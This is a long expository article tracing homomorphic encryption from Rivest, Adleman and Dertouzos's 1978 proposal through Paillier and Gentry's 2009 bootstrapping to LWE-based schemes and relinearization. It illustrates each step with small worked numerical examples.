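# The origins of homomorphic encryption: from the 1978 proposal to Gentry's 2009 scheme and its successors

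## Encryption that allows one operation: from the 1978 proposal to Paillier

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The owner encrypts the data, the computer works on the encrypted form, and the owner decrypts the answer. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978), a year after Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir had devised the encryption scheme RSA. For three decades, the schemes that remained unbroken allowed only a narrow range of calculations, usually a single operation such as addition. Craig Gentry built the first scheme for arbitrary computation in 2009, and the schemes in use today followed within ten years.

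Cryptographers call data plaintext before encryption and ciphertext after it. Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Such a scheme has three algorithms, one each for generating the keys, encrypting and decrypting. A homomorphic scheme has a fourth, called evaluation, which takes a function f and ciphertexts of m₁, m₂, … and produces a ciphertext that decrypts to f(m₁, m₂, …). Evaluation doesn't need the secret key, so anyone can run it.

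Homomorphic schemes differ in which computations they allow. A partially homomorphic scheme allows one operation, such as addition or multiplication, any number of times. A somewhat homomorphic scheme allows both, but only a limited number of times. A leveled scheme allows any computation up to a depth that the owner fixes when making the keys, where depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each feeds the next. Fully homomorphic encryption, or FHE, allows any computation of any length. Addition and multiplication are enough for this because, on single bits, multiplication is AND, and addition is XOR when only the remainder after division by 2 is kept. Together with the constant 1, these operations can build any digital circuit.

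Cryptographers also require a homomorphic scheme to be compact, which means that however complicated f is, the ciphertext produced by evaluation must stay below a fixed length and take no more work to decrypt. Halevi (2017) points out in *Homomorphic Encryption* that any secure encryption scheme would otherwise count as "homomorphic", because the server could attach a description of f to the ciphertexts and send them back for the owner to decrypt and compute f at home. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, a talk on a later scheme, van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues compare the server to a jeweller's workers, who assemble a ring inside a locked glove box to which only the jeweller has the key. A server that returns the ciphertexts with f attached is like workers who leave the jeweller to make the ring.

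### The loan company

Rivest and colleagues began with the example of a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing service, a large computer that many customers rent at once. The company does not trust the service's systems programmers, so it encrypts its records and decrypts them only at its home office. It still wants to know the average size of its outstanding loans, the income to expect from next month's payments, and the number of loans over $5,000.

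The company could buy its own computer. It could also fetch the records and decrypt them on a terminal in the office, which would require a lot of communication, or persuade the service to modify its hardware so that decrypted data exist only briefly inside the processor. The remaining option was to encrypt the records with what Rivest and colleagues named a "privacy homomorphism". In algebra, a homomorphism is a map that respects operations, so combining two elements and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each and then combining. Here the map is decryption. Rivest and colleagues wanted all the operations to be fast and an encoded record to take up little more space than the original. Someone who had seen many encoded records, even alongside their originals, should still be unable to decode the rest.

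They also found that the service must not be able to tell which of two encoded numbers is larger if it can also encode constants. A dishonest programmer could double an encoded 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on until the result exceeds the encoded loan, then find the loan amount by repeatedly halving the interval. For a loan of under a million dollars, this takes about 40 comparisons. Tests for equality can be dangerous too. If the service can add, multiply, and test whether two encoded whole numbers are equal or whether one is zero, it can check any x against any constant k, because a non-zero x equals k exactly when x² equals the sum of k copies of x.

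This is a problem for the question about loans over $5,000, which needs a comparison, but only if the service can see each comparison's result. In a fully homomorphic scheme, the result is an encrypted yes or no, so the programmer can't begin the search.

### Five sample schemes, four of them broken

Rivest and colleagues gave five sample schemes to support the hypothesis that useful privacy homomorphisms may exist, but warned that some were weak. In the discussion printed with the paper, Michael Rabin objected that an adversary often knows part of the data. For example, a bank's depositor knows what went into the account. Rivest replied that all the schemes were probably open to some attack of that kind, and that none was very satisfactory.

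In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, a paper for Eurocrypt 1987, Brickell and Yacobi (1988) broke every sample scheme from the 1978 proposal except RSA. Two of the broken schemes are insecure against an attacker who knows a few plaintexts and their ciphertexts.

The simpler of these writes numbers in a secret base. In base 17, the number 23 becomes (1, 6) and 44 becomes (2, 10). (The 1978 paper mistakenly encodes 23 as (1, 4), which is 21.) The service multiplies the two as polynomials, without carrying, and gets (2, 22, 60). The owner then computes 2·17² + 22·17 + 60 = 1012, which is 23·44. But a number always differs from its last digit by a multiple of the base, so an attacker who knows both plaintexts can compute 23 − 6 = 17 and 44 − 10 = 34 and take their greatest common divisor to find the secret base, 17.

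The same attack works on a scheme that encodes a number as its remainders on division by two secret primes p and q. With p = 11 and q = 13, the number 50 becomes (6, 11) and 100 becomes (1, 9). The differences 50 − 6 = 44 and 100 − 1 = 99 have greatest common divisor 11, and the second remainders reveal 13 in the same way. Larger primes don't prevent the attack, because the differences are always exact multiples of the secret primes. Later researchers repaired such schemes by adding "noise", a small random error, to each encoding. In *Homomorphic encryption*, Gentry (2022) traces today's fully homomorphic schemes to that repair.

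The other two broken schemes fail even if the attacker knows no plaintexts. One treats the binary digits of a number as the coefficients of a polynomial and publishes the polynomial's values at several secret points. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, which gives Z³ + Z² + 1, and the value is 151 at the secret point 5. The owner reconstructs the polynomial from its values and evaluates it at 2 to get 13 back. The attacker guesses the polynomial's degree. If it is 3, the secret point should be the cube root of 151 rounded down, which is 5, and 151 in base 5 is 1101. This contains only zeros and ones, so the guess is very probably correct. A guess of degree 2 would give 12 as the secret point, but 151 in base 12 contains a 7, which rules that guess out.

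The last of the four encodes x as g^x modulo n, the remainder when g^x is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes p and q. Multiplying two encodings adds the exponents, so this scheme allows addition. To decode, the owner must recover x from g^x modulo p. This is a discrete logarithm, and the owner's method for finding it is fast only if p − 1 is a product of small primes. But a factoring method that John Pollard published in 1974 is fast in exactly that case. The attacker multiplies small primes together until the product E is a multiple of p − 1. For almost any number u, p then divides u^E − 1, and the greatest common divisor of u^E − 1 and n reveals p. The attack requires only n, which the service must have to multiply encodings.

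Brickell and Yacobi then looked for a more limited scheme, one that allows the addition of at most R messages. Adding two or three is enough for a telephone conference in which the exchange adds the encrypted voices. They had a candidate that seemed to resist ciphertext-only attacks, but they knew of no scheme, even of this limited kind, that anyone thought safe against known-plaintext attacks.

### RSA and semantic security

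RSA was the only one of the 1978 proposal's sample schemes that remained unbroken. Its public key is a number n = pq and an exponent e, and a message m encrypts to m^e modulo n. The secret key is an exponent d, and raising a ciphertext to the power d modulo n recovers the message. Since x^e · y^e = (xy)^e, the product of two ciphertexts is a ciphertext of the product. For example, with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the messages 2 and 4 encrypt to 8 and 31. The product of these ciphertexts is 248, which is 17 modulo 33, and 17 decrypts to 17⁷ modulo 33 = 8, the product of 2 and 4.

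Brickell and Yacobi called this homomorphism as secure as RSA, which is reassuring for a message picked at random from a huge range. But unpadded RSA, the plain version just described, doesn't protect loan amounts, because it encrypts the same message the same way every time and anyone can encrypt with the public key. A systems programmer can encrypt every whole-dollar amount up to a million within minutes on a modern computer, then look up each record in the resulting table.

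Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, introduced the standard now known as semantic security. It requires that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about the plaintext from the ciphertext could also be worked out efficiently without it. One of their examples was a card game over the telephone, which is spoiled if the encryption reveals even the colour of a card. No deterministic scheme can meet this standard, because each plaintext always has the same ciphertext under a given key. The ciphertext therefore reveals at least whether the plaintext is one of those that encrypt to an even number.

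An equivalent definition, called IND-CPA, uses a game. An adversary with the public key chooses two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary has to guess which. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary does better than chance by more than a negligible margin. An adversary can win against unpadded RSA by encrypting both messages and comparing the results with the challenger's ciphertext. A secure scheme must therefore add fresh randomness to every encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Users of RSA do this by padding the message with random data, but then multiplying ciphertexts no longer multiplies the messages. Halevi asks why a server that picks out an encrypted file in response to an encrypted request cannot see which of its stored files it is sending back. The randomness prevents this, because in a semantically secure scheme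 the returned ciphertext looks unrelated to any of the stored ones.

The adversary in this game never sees a decryption. Homomorphic schemes would be insecure in a stronger game that let the adversary request decryptions. If a scheme allows addition, for example, the adversary can turn a ciphertext of m into a ciphertext of m + 1, ask for its decryption and subtract 1 to recover m.

Two schemes of the 1980s were homomorphic and semantically secure. Goldwasser and Micali encrypt a single bit as a random square or a random non-square of a suitable kind modulo n = pq, so the product of two ciphertexts encrypts the XOR of the bits. Their scheme is secure under the quadratic residuosity assumption, that nobody can efficiently tell such squares from such non-squares without the factors of n. Taher ElGamal's scheme encrypts m as the pair (g^t, m·h^t), where t is random and h = g^s for a secret s.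 It allows multiplication and is semantically secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, that nobody who sees g^x and g^y can efficiently tell g^(xy) from a random power of g.

### Paillier's scheme

Neither scheme is much use for adding up loans. XOR is not ordinary addition, and Goldwasser–Micali encryption with a 2,048-bit modulus turns each bit into 2,048 bits. Paillier solved both problems in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (1999) by working modulo n² instead of n.

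The public key is again n = pq, a product of two large primes. To encrypt a message m between 0 and n − 1, one picks a random r that shares no factor with n and computes

Enc(m, r) = (1 + n)^m · r^n mod n².

Paillier allowed other bases in place of 1 + n. In his 2002 overview, *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography*, he wrote that using 1 + n makes no difference to security and speeds up encryption.

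The message sits in the first factor and the second factor hides it. If one multiplies out (1 + n)^m, every term after the first two contains n², so modulo n² only 1 + mn remains. Anyone could read m off that. The owner therefore needs a way to remove r^n, and the secret key provides one. It is λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, and for every permitted r the number r^(nλ) leaves 1 modulo n². Raising the ciphertext c to the power λ thus wipes out the randomness and leaves 1 + mλn. Subtracting 1, dividing by n and then dividing by λ gives the message:

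m = L(c^λ mod n²) · λ⁻¹ mod n, where L(u) = (u − 1)/n.

Here λ⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by λ modulo n.

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages. The first factors combine to (1 + n)^(m₁ + m₂) and the second factors to (r₁r₂)^n, so the product is an ordinary ciphertext of m₁ + m₂ with randomness r₁r₂.

A reader can follow this by hand with p = 3 and q = 5, which give n = 15, n² = 225 and λ = 4.

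- For the message 2 with r = 2, the first factor is 1 + 2·15 = 31 and the second is 2¹⁵ mod 225 = 143. Their product modulo 225 is 158.
- For the message 3 with r = 4, the factors are 46 and 4¹⁵ mod 225 = 199, and the ciphertext is 154.
- The server, which knows neither message, computes 158 · 154 mod 225 = 32.
- The owner computes 32⁴ mod 225 = 76 and L(76) = 75/15 = 5. Since 4 · 4 = 16 leaves 1 modulo 15, λ⁻¹ is 4, and 5 · 4 = 20 leaves 5 modulo 15.

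The answer is 5, which is correct. Sums wrap around at n, which matters when n is 15 but not when n is 2,048 bits long. A ciphertext is twice as long as n, no matter how many numbers have been added together.

The loan company now has its total and can work out its average. Elections are another natural use. *A Survey of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Coron, 2017) describes a version in which each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1, anyone can multiply the ciphertexts together, and the officials decrypt only the final count.

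The security of the scheme rests on the decisional composite residuosity assumption. An n-th residue modulo n² is a number of the form y^n mod n², and the assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell n-th residues from other numbers modulo n² without the factors of n. The encryptions of 0 are exactly the n-th residues, and c encrypts m precisely when c divided by (1 + n)^m is an n-th residue. Paillier concluded that the scheme is semantically secure if and only if the assumption holds. For a given n, no ciphertexts are especially weak, because anyone can turn a particular instance of the problem into a random one. Anyone who can factor n can recognise n-th residues, but Paillier had no proof of the converse and doubted that there was one, so the scheme could in principle be broken even if factoring is hard.

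### One multiplication

The company cannot calculate its interest income with addition alone if both the balances and the interest rates are encrypted, because it has to multiply each balance by its rate. In 2005 Boneh, Goh and Nissim found a way to do one multiplication as well as any number of additions on encrypted values (*Evaluating 2-DNF Formulas on Ciphertexts*).

Boneh, Goh and Nissim use a group of points on an elliptic curve, a set with its own form of multiplication, whose size n is the product of two secret primes q₁ and q₂. A message m encrypts to g^m · h^r, where r is random, g generates the whole group and h generates a subgroup of size q₁. As in Paillier's scheme, multiplying ciphertexts adds the messages. The scheme also has a bilinear map e, which takes two elements of the group to one element of a second group and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). Applying e to two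 ciphertexts therefore multiplies their messages. The result is a valid ciphertext in the second group, where messages can still be added but not multiplied again, because e takes only elements of the first group as input.

Decryption is practical only when the result is fairly small. Raising a ciphertext to the power q₁ removes h^r but leaves m in the exponent, and the owner has to find it by search, in roughly √T steps if m is at most T. Suppose the company has 1,000 loans of $5,000 at 10 percent, with rates in hundredths of a percent. The sum of balances times rates is 5 billion, so the search takes about 70,000 steps, which a computer can do quickly. For a result hundreds of bits long, the search would be infeasible. Semantic security depends on the subgroup decision assumption, which Boneh and colleagues introduced for this scheme. It holds that nobody can efficiently tell a random element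 of the small subgroup from a random element of the whole group without the factors of n. Boneh and colleagues noted that encryption allowing both operations without such a limit was a long-standing open question that went back to Rivest and colleagues.

A large quantum computer would break every scheme in this section that ordinary computers have not already broken. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let it factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms efficiently. Factoring the public number n breaks RSA, Goldwasser–Micali and Paillier, and computing a discrete logarithm reveals ElGamal's secret s. The secret key in the scheme of Boneh, Goh and Nissim is one of the prime factors of its public number n.

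## How Gentry's 2009 scheme allowed any computation

Boneh, Goh and Nissim's scheme allowed only one multiplication. Four years later Craig Gentry, a doctoral student of Boneh's at Stanford, removed the limit. In his dissertation, *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, Gentry (2009) recalls that Boneh had promised an immediate diploma to any new student who solved the problem. Gentry's method starts from a scheme that allows a limited number of additions and multiplications. Before a ciphertext reaches the limit, the server runs the scheme's own decryption on it in encrypted form, which allows more operations.

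### Programs as sums and products of bits

With multiplication as AND and addition as XOR, NOT x is 1 + x, and x OR y is x + y + xy. These are enough for the loan company's comparison. Take two-bit numbers with high bits x₁ and y₁ and low bits x₀ and y₀. The number x is larger than y exactly when

x₁(1 + y₁) + (1 + x₁ + y₁) · x₀(1 + y₀)

equals 1. The first term is 1 if x has the larger high bit, and the second is 1 if the high bits agree and x has the larger low bit. Longer numbers continue the pattern.

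An "if" in a program becomes b·u + (1 + b)·v, which is u when b is 1 and v when b is 0. The server computes both branches without learning which result is used. According to Gentry's shorter 2010 account, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, a program of T steps becomes a circuit of roughly T log T gates. Some shortcuts are lost. A binary search normally looks at only a few entries of a sorted list, but here the server has to process them all, because skipping an entry would reveal that it was irrelevant.

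### Noise in the integer scheme

The limit on operations is easiest to see in the scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, which uses nothing but whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, one picks a large random q and a small random e and computes

c = pq + 2e + m.

The owner decrypts with m = (c mod p) mod 2, where c mod p is the remainder between −p/2 and p/2. This remainder, 2e + m, is the ciphertext's noise. It is odd if the message is 1 and even if the message is 0.

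With p = 101, the numbers 712, 510 and 308 are all encryptions of 1, because each is a multiple of 101 plus 5. Adding ciphertexts adds their noise, and multiplying ciphertexts multiplies it:

| Computation | Result | Noise | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 510 | 1,222 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 · 510 | 363,120 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 712 · 510 · 308 | 111,840,960 | 125 | 24 | 0 | 1 |

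In the last row, the noise exceeds 50.5, half of p, so it wraps round from 125 to 24. Because 24 is even, the owner gets the wrong bit without any warning.

Real keys leave more room for noise. For a scheme that should withstand about 2^λ steps of attack, Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a p of λ² bits and a q of λ⁵ bits. Taken literally with λ = 128, this makes p 16,384 bits long, and a product of 127 fresh ciphertexts still decrypts correctly. A ciphertext can be squared repeatedly for only six rounds, because each squaring doubles the length of the noise. Each encrypted bit also needs a ciphertext of about 4 gigabytes.

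The noise also makes the scheme secure. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and an attacker could find p with greatest common divisors, as Brickell and Yacobi did with the 1978 schemes. The toy example is still vulnerable to this attack, because all three ciphertexts have the same noise and 712 − 510 = 202 is exactly 2·101. If the noise is random and large enough, the attacker has only near-multiples of p. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the scheme is semantically secure if recovering p from many near-multiples is hard, which they called the approximate GCD problem. Until then, they wrote, cryptographers had widely believed that schemes of this form were inherently insecure. Bram Cohen had posted a similar scheme to a mailing list in 2000 but had not considered multiplication.

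To let others encrypt, the owner publishes a list of encryptions of 0, such as 406 = 4·101 + 2 and 610 = 6·101 + 4. Anyone can then encrypt a 1 by adding 1 to the sum of a random selection from the list. For example, 1 + 406 + 610 = 1,017, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Because 7 is odd, it decrypts to 1.

### Bootstrapping

The owner could remove the noise by decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting the result again. The server cannot do this because it has no key. Gentry's idea was to give the server an encrypted copy of the key, which lets it do the decryption homomorphically.

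1. The owner encrypts each bit of the first secret key under the second public key and publishes the results.
2. The server takes a noisy ciphertext c, which encrypts m under the first key, and encrypts each bit of c under the second public key. The message is now under two layers of encryption.
3. The server evaluates the decryption circuit on the encrypted bits of the key and of c. Decrypting c with the first secret key gives m, so this evaluation gives an encryption of m under the second key.

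Evaluating the decryption circuit homomorphically removes the inner layer of encryption and leaves the outer layer in place. It also removes the old noise, because decryption outputs just the bit m, however noisy c was, as long as c could still be decrypted correctly. The evaluation adds new noise because it consists of additions and multiplications. But its inputs are fresh ciphertexts and the circuit is the same every time, so the new noise always stays below the same fixed bound.

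Suppose decryption fails above 1,000 bits of noise and bootstrapping leaves 400. The server can multiply two bootstrapped ciphertexts, which gives 800 bits, bootstrap the product back to 400, and multiply again. If bootstrapping left 600 bits, the first multiplication would produce 1,200 and decryption would fail. The scheme must therefore be able to evaluate its own decryption plus one more operation, and Gentry calls such a scheme "bootstrappable". The extra operation can be NAND, the negation of AND, since NAND gates are enough to build any circuit. Bootstrapping after each gate brings the noise back under the same bound, so the server can evaluate a circuit of any size.

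In Gentry's version of the jeweller's workshop, the glove boxes are defective and the gloves stiffen after a minute. The jeweller therefore gives the worker several boxes, each with the key to the previous one locked inside. When the gloves of the first box stiffen, the worker pushes it into the second, unlocks it there and continues working on the ring. This works if the worker can unlock a box in less than a minute, with a little time left to work on the ring.

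### Ideal lattices

Bootstrapping made simple decryption valuable. RSA and ElGamal are poor candidates for it because they decrypt by exponentiation, a long chain of multiplications that nobody knows how to parallelize well. Lattice-based schemes decrypt mainly by multiplying a matrix by a vector and rounding, which takes a much shallower circuit.

A lattice is the regular grid of points reached by adding whole-number multiples of a set of vectors, called a basis. The same lattice has many bases. Rounding finds the lattice point closest to a given point when the basis vectors are short and nearly perpendicular, but usually gives the wrong point when they are long and skewed. The key's owner keeps a short, nearly perpendicular basis secret and publishes a long, skewed one. A ciphertext is a point near the lattice, and its offset from the closest lattice point contains the message.

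This gives addition, but points on an ordinary lattice have no useful multiplication. Gentry therefore used polynomials with whole-number coefficients, shortened after each multiplication by a rule such as xⁿ = −1. Each polynomial is also a vector, the list of its n coefficients. An ideal is a set of these polynomials that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any polynomial at all. An ideal lattice is the grid that the members form as vectors. If two ciphertexts are j₁ + e₁ and j₂ + e₂, with j₁ and j₂ in the ideal and small offsets e₁ and e₂, their product is

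(j₁j₂ + j₁e₂ + e₁j₂) + e₁e₂.

Everything in the brackets belongs to the ideal, so the product is again a lattice point plus a fairly small offset. The integer scheme works the same way, with the multiples of p as its ideal.

A simplified two-dimensional version sets x² = −1 and uses the ideal of all multiples of 4 + 9x. Multiplying 4 + 9x by x gives −9 + 4x, so (4, 9) and (−9, 4) form a good basis for the lattice. The vectors (97, 0) and (22, 1) generate the same lattice and serve as the public key. Because 22 + x is in the ideal, anyone can replace x by −22 and work modulo 97.

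- To encrypt 1, pick an offset with an odd constant term and an even coefficient of x, such as 1 + 2x. Replacing x gives 1 − 44 = −43, which is 54 modulo 97.
- The owner rounds (54, 0) with the good basis to the lattice point (53, −2). The offset is 1 + 2x, its constant term is odd, and the message is 1.
- The server multiplies the ciphertext by itself and gets 54² = 2,916, which is 6 modulo 97.
- The owner rounds (6, 0) to (9, −4). The offset is −3 + 4x, which is the square of 1 + 2x, and −3 is odd, so the answer is 1.

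Rounding (6, 0) with the public basis gives the lattice point (0, 0) and an offset of 6, which is even and so gives the wrong answer. In two dimensions an attacker can find the right point by drawing the grid, so a secure scheme needs thousands of dimensions.

### Squashing

The scheme still could not evaluate its own decryption. In the integer scheme, the message is the XOR of the last bit of c and the last bit of c/p rounded to the nearest whole number. For c = 712, the quotient rounds to 7. Since 712 is even and 7 is odd, the message is 1. The division is difficult because the server has to multiply c by 1/p with about as many bits of precision as p has, and a single bit of the result can depend on products of that many input bits. With the sizes above, the server would need products of about 16,000 encrypted bits, but the scheme can only handle products of 127. Making p longer makes the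 division longer too. Gentry found that whether the lattice scheme could evaluate its own decryption was "a close call", but no choice of parameters seemed to work.

Gentry's solution, known as squashing, does most of the division before bootstrapping begins. In the integer version, the owner adds a hint to the public key, a long list of numbers between 0 and 2. A small secret subset of them adds up to 1/p once multiples of 2 are dropped. Whoever produces a ciphertext also multiplies it by every number on the list, drops multiples of 2 from the products, rounds them to a few binary places, and attaches them to the ciphertext. To decrypt, the owner only has to add up the products that belong to the subset. The new secret key is a string of zeros and ones that marks the subset.

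With p = 101, suppose the subset consists of 1.3 and 0.7099. They add up to 2.0099, which leaves 0.0099, or about 1/101, after removing multiples of 2. Multiplying each number by the ciphertext 712 gives about 925.6 and 505.4, which leave 1.6 and 1.4 in the same way. These add up to about 3. This is odd, as 7 was, and 712 is even, so the message is again 1.

A sum of a few short numbers has replaced a product of two long ones. The server can compute the sum by counting the ones in each binary column. For three bits a, b and c, the last bit of the count is a + b + c and the bit before it is ab + ac + bc. Longer columns need products of more bits, but never more than the size of the secret subset, because all the other entries are zero. Multiplying the ciphertext by the list adds no noise, because the server does this before encrypting the ciphertext a second time. Gentry took the approach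 from server-aided cryptography, in which a smartcard leaves the most demanding part of a decryption to a server that holds a hint about the key. In his scheme, the encrypter does that part of the decryption.

### Three assumptions

Gentry's scheme is secure if three assumptions hold. One is that certain problems on ideal lattices are hard. The simplest version of this assumption is that nobody with only the bad basis can efficiently tell a point unusually close to the lattice from a random one. Gentry proved, for a variant of the scheme before squashing, that an efficient attack would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors even in the hardest ideal lattices of the chosen kind. As far as anyone knew in 2009, these problems were typically as hard on ideal lattices as on other lattices, though attackers have since learned to exploit ideal lattices' extra structure in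 some cases.

Squashing relies on the sparse subset sum assumption, that nobody can efficiently find the small subset given the list and the subset's sum. The assumption would fail if the subset were small enough to find by trying every possibility, or if the list were too short. But a larger subset makes decryption more complex, so the scheme has to tolerate more noise, which makes the lattice problem easier. By Gentry's rough estimate, known attacks take about 2^s steps for a subset of size s and about 2^(n/s) steps for a lattice of dimension n. The best compromise is to set s to the square root of n. For attacks to take 2¹²⁸ steps, the dimension must then be about 128², or 16,384.

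The remaining assumption is circular security, that publishing an encryption of the secret key under its own public key does no harm.

### Circular security

Each bootstrapping re-encrypts the message under the next key. If the owner encrypts the secret key under the matching public key, the server can bootstrap any number of times with a single key pair.

Semantic security does not guarantee that a scheme stays secure when it encrypts its own secret key, a property called circular security. In the IND-CPA game, the adversary chooses the messages but cannot choose the secret key without knowing it. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan (2024) give a simple counterexample in *SoK*, a survey of the question. Any secure scheme can be changed so that encryption outputs the secret key in the clear when the message is that key. The changed scheme is as secure as the original until someone encrypts the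 key, which reveals it. Bootstrapping avoids this counterexample by encrypting the key bit by bit, but researchers have built more elaborate schemes that fail in that case too. Any proof of circular security therefore has to use specific properties of the scheme.

The owner can avoid the assumption with a chain of keys, encrypting the first secret key under the second public key, the second under the third, and so on. The last secret key is never encrypted, so by semantic security no efficient attacker could tell if zeros were encrypted in place of the second-last key. After that replacement, nothing published contains the second-last key, and the same argument applies to each earlier key in turn. A single key pair has no unencrypted secret key from which to start this argument. But the chain gives only a leveled scheme, which needs a new key for each level of the circuit, so the public key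 grows with the depth and the owner must fix the maximum depth in advance.

Gentry showed how to modify a bootstrappable scheme so that it was provably circular-secure, but the proof holds only in an idealised model where a hash function behaves like a truly random function. Fifteen years later, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan called it embarrassing that nobody had proved circular security for the schemes based on learning with errors, the lattice-related problem that most later schemes use. They proposed a single conjecture, circLWE, to cover several of these schemes, and proved a weaker, linear version of it from the standard assumption. The full conjecture is still open, and their results do not directly apply to the faster polynomial variants that people use in practice.

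In theory, fully homomorphic encryption can be built without assuming circular security. One way is to use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two that do the same thing become impossible to tell apart. This approach had required assuming that certain problems resist even attackers with more than polynomial time. Bitansky and Solomon (2023) built the first scheme that needs neither that assumption nor circular security. They used functional encryption, in which a key reveals only one chosen function of the plaintext. For schemes based on learning with errors, the problem remained in August 2026, when Yang, Yu and Susilo (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE*, described circular-secure learning with errors as the assumption needed even for basic security.

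The main evidence for circular security is that nobody has found an attack on the encryption schemes themselves. But Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan point out that circular security assumptions have had too little scrutiny. Other researchers had proposed related assumptions for building obfuscation, which they described as similar to those behind homomorphic encryption, and attackers soon broke them.

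### The first implementation

In 2010, Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren made the first attempt to implement Gentry's scheme. They got the somewhat homomorphic part to work but not bootstrapping, which they estimated needed a lattice of dimension 2²⁷ (about 134 million). They could not generate keys beyond dimension 2,048.

Gentry and Halevi described the first working version in *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, presented in 2011. They cut key generation from hours or days to seconds or minutes. They also simplified the squashed decryption so that it needed products of only 15 encrypted bits, where Smart and Vercauteren had expected a few hundred. In dimension 2,048, the public key was 70 megabytes and one bootstrapping took 30 seconds on a single processor. In dimension 32,768, the key was 2.3 gigabytes and a bootstrapping took 30 minutes. Their "rather crude"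 analysis suggested that the scheme might be secure in practice from dimension 8,192 or 32,768.

For the loan company, this would have been very slow. Checking whether a 20-bit loan amount exceeds a public threshold of $5,000 takes about 20 multiplications. At one bootstrapping per multiplication in the largest setting, each loan would take 10 hours, and 1,000 loans would take more than a year. Later schemes based on learning with errors made decryption simple enough to bootstrap without squashing, so they didn't need the sparse subset sum assumption.

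## How the BGV, BFV, CKKS and TFHE schemes work

The four schemes in common use today hide data by adding small errors, called noise, to linear equations. They differ in where they put the message relative to the noise and in how the server keeps the noise small.

### Learning with errors

Oded Regev introduced the learning with errors problem, or LWE, in 2005. The secret s is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. An attacker sees many pairs (a, b), in which a is a random list of n numbers and

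b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q.

Here ⟨a, s⟩ stands for a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, and e is a fresh random error much smaller than q. Without the errors, anyone could find s from about n equations by ordinary algebra. The LWE assumption is that the errors prevent anyone from efficiently telling these pairs from pairs in which b is completely random.

Because b looks random, it can hide a message. To encrypt a bit m, one computes b = ⟨a, s⟩ + 2e + m mod q and sends (a, b). The owner of s subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from b, which leaves 2e + m. As in the integer scheme, an odd result means m is 1, and a published list of encryptions of 0 lets other people encrypt.

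Real secrets contain hundreds of numbers or more, but a single number is enough for an example. Let q = 1,111 and s = 3. With a = 200 and e = 4, the bit 1 encrypts to (200, 609), and the owner recovers 609 − 600 = 9, which is odd. With a = 500 and e = 2, the same bit encrypts to (500, 394), which leaves 5 modulo 1,111. The sum of the ciphertexts is (700, 1,003), which leaves 14. This is even, as it should be, because 1 XOR 1 = 0.

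Ring-LWE, which Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev introduced in 2010, replaces the lists with polynomials. The equation becomes b = a·s + e, where all four are polynomials with d coefficients modulo q, multiplied under the rule x^d = −1. One such equation replaces d ordinary ones. With n = 1,024, an LWE ciphertext contains 1,025 numbers and encrypts one bit, whereas a Ring-LWE ciphertext with d = 1,024 contains 2,048 numbers and can encrypt up to 1,024 bits. Computers can also multiply polynomials quickly with the fast Fourier transform, but the added algebraic structure might help an attacker.

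To calculate with many numbers at once, one stores them as a polynomial's values at fixed points rather than as its coefficients, which multiplication would mix together. For example, let d = 2 and work modulo 5, where the points 2 and 3 both satisfy x² = −1. The polynomial 1 + x has the values 3 and 4 at these points, and 2x has the values 4 and 1. Their product is 2x + 2x² = 3 + 2x, which has the values 2 and 4. These are 3·4 and 4·1 modulo 5, so one polynomial multiplication has multiplied two pairs of numbers. With larger d, a single ciphertext has thousands of positions for numbers, called slots.

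### Relinearization

Gentry's scheme needed ideals for multiplication, and LWE has none. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan, in *Efficient Fully Homomorphic Encryption from (Standard) LWE* (2011), found another way to multiply. They treated a ciphertext as the expression b − ⟨a, x⟩, which gives the noise when x is the secret. Multiplying two of these expressions multiplies the noise, and with it the messages. For the two ciphertexts above,

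(609 − 200x)(394 − 500x) = −30 − 5x + 10x² mod 1,111.

At x = 3 this is 45, the product of 9 and 5, and it is odd because 1 AND 1 is 1.

But the result has three coefficients, while each input had two. For a secret of 1,024 numbers, the product has more than 500,000 coefficients, one for every pair of secret numbers, and the next multiplication produces far more.

Relinearization shrinks the ciphertext again. The owner publishes encryptions of s and s² under a new secret t. When the server substitutes these into the expression, the s² disappears and only a linear expression in t remains. Multiplying an encryption of s² by 10 would also multiply its noise by 10, and in practice coefficients can be as large as q. The owner therefore also publishes encryptions of 2s², 4s², 8s² and so on, and likewise for s. The server can then get an encryption of 10s² by adding the encryptions of 8s² and 2s².

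Suppose t = 2 and the owner has published these:

| Encrypted value | Ciphertext under t |
|---|---|
| 2s² = 18 | (100, 220) |
| 8s² = 72 | (300, 670) |
| s = 3 | (50, 105) |
| 4s = 12 | (70, 154) |

The server adds the first two, subtracts the last two and includes the constant −30, which gives (280, 601). The owner computes 601 − 2·280 = 41. The small errors in the published values have changed 45 to 41, but the result is still odd. For more multiplications, the owner publishes a chain of such keys, each encrypting products of the previous secret's numbers.

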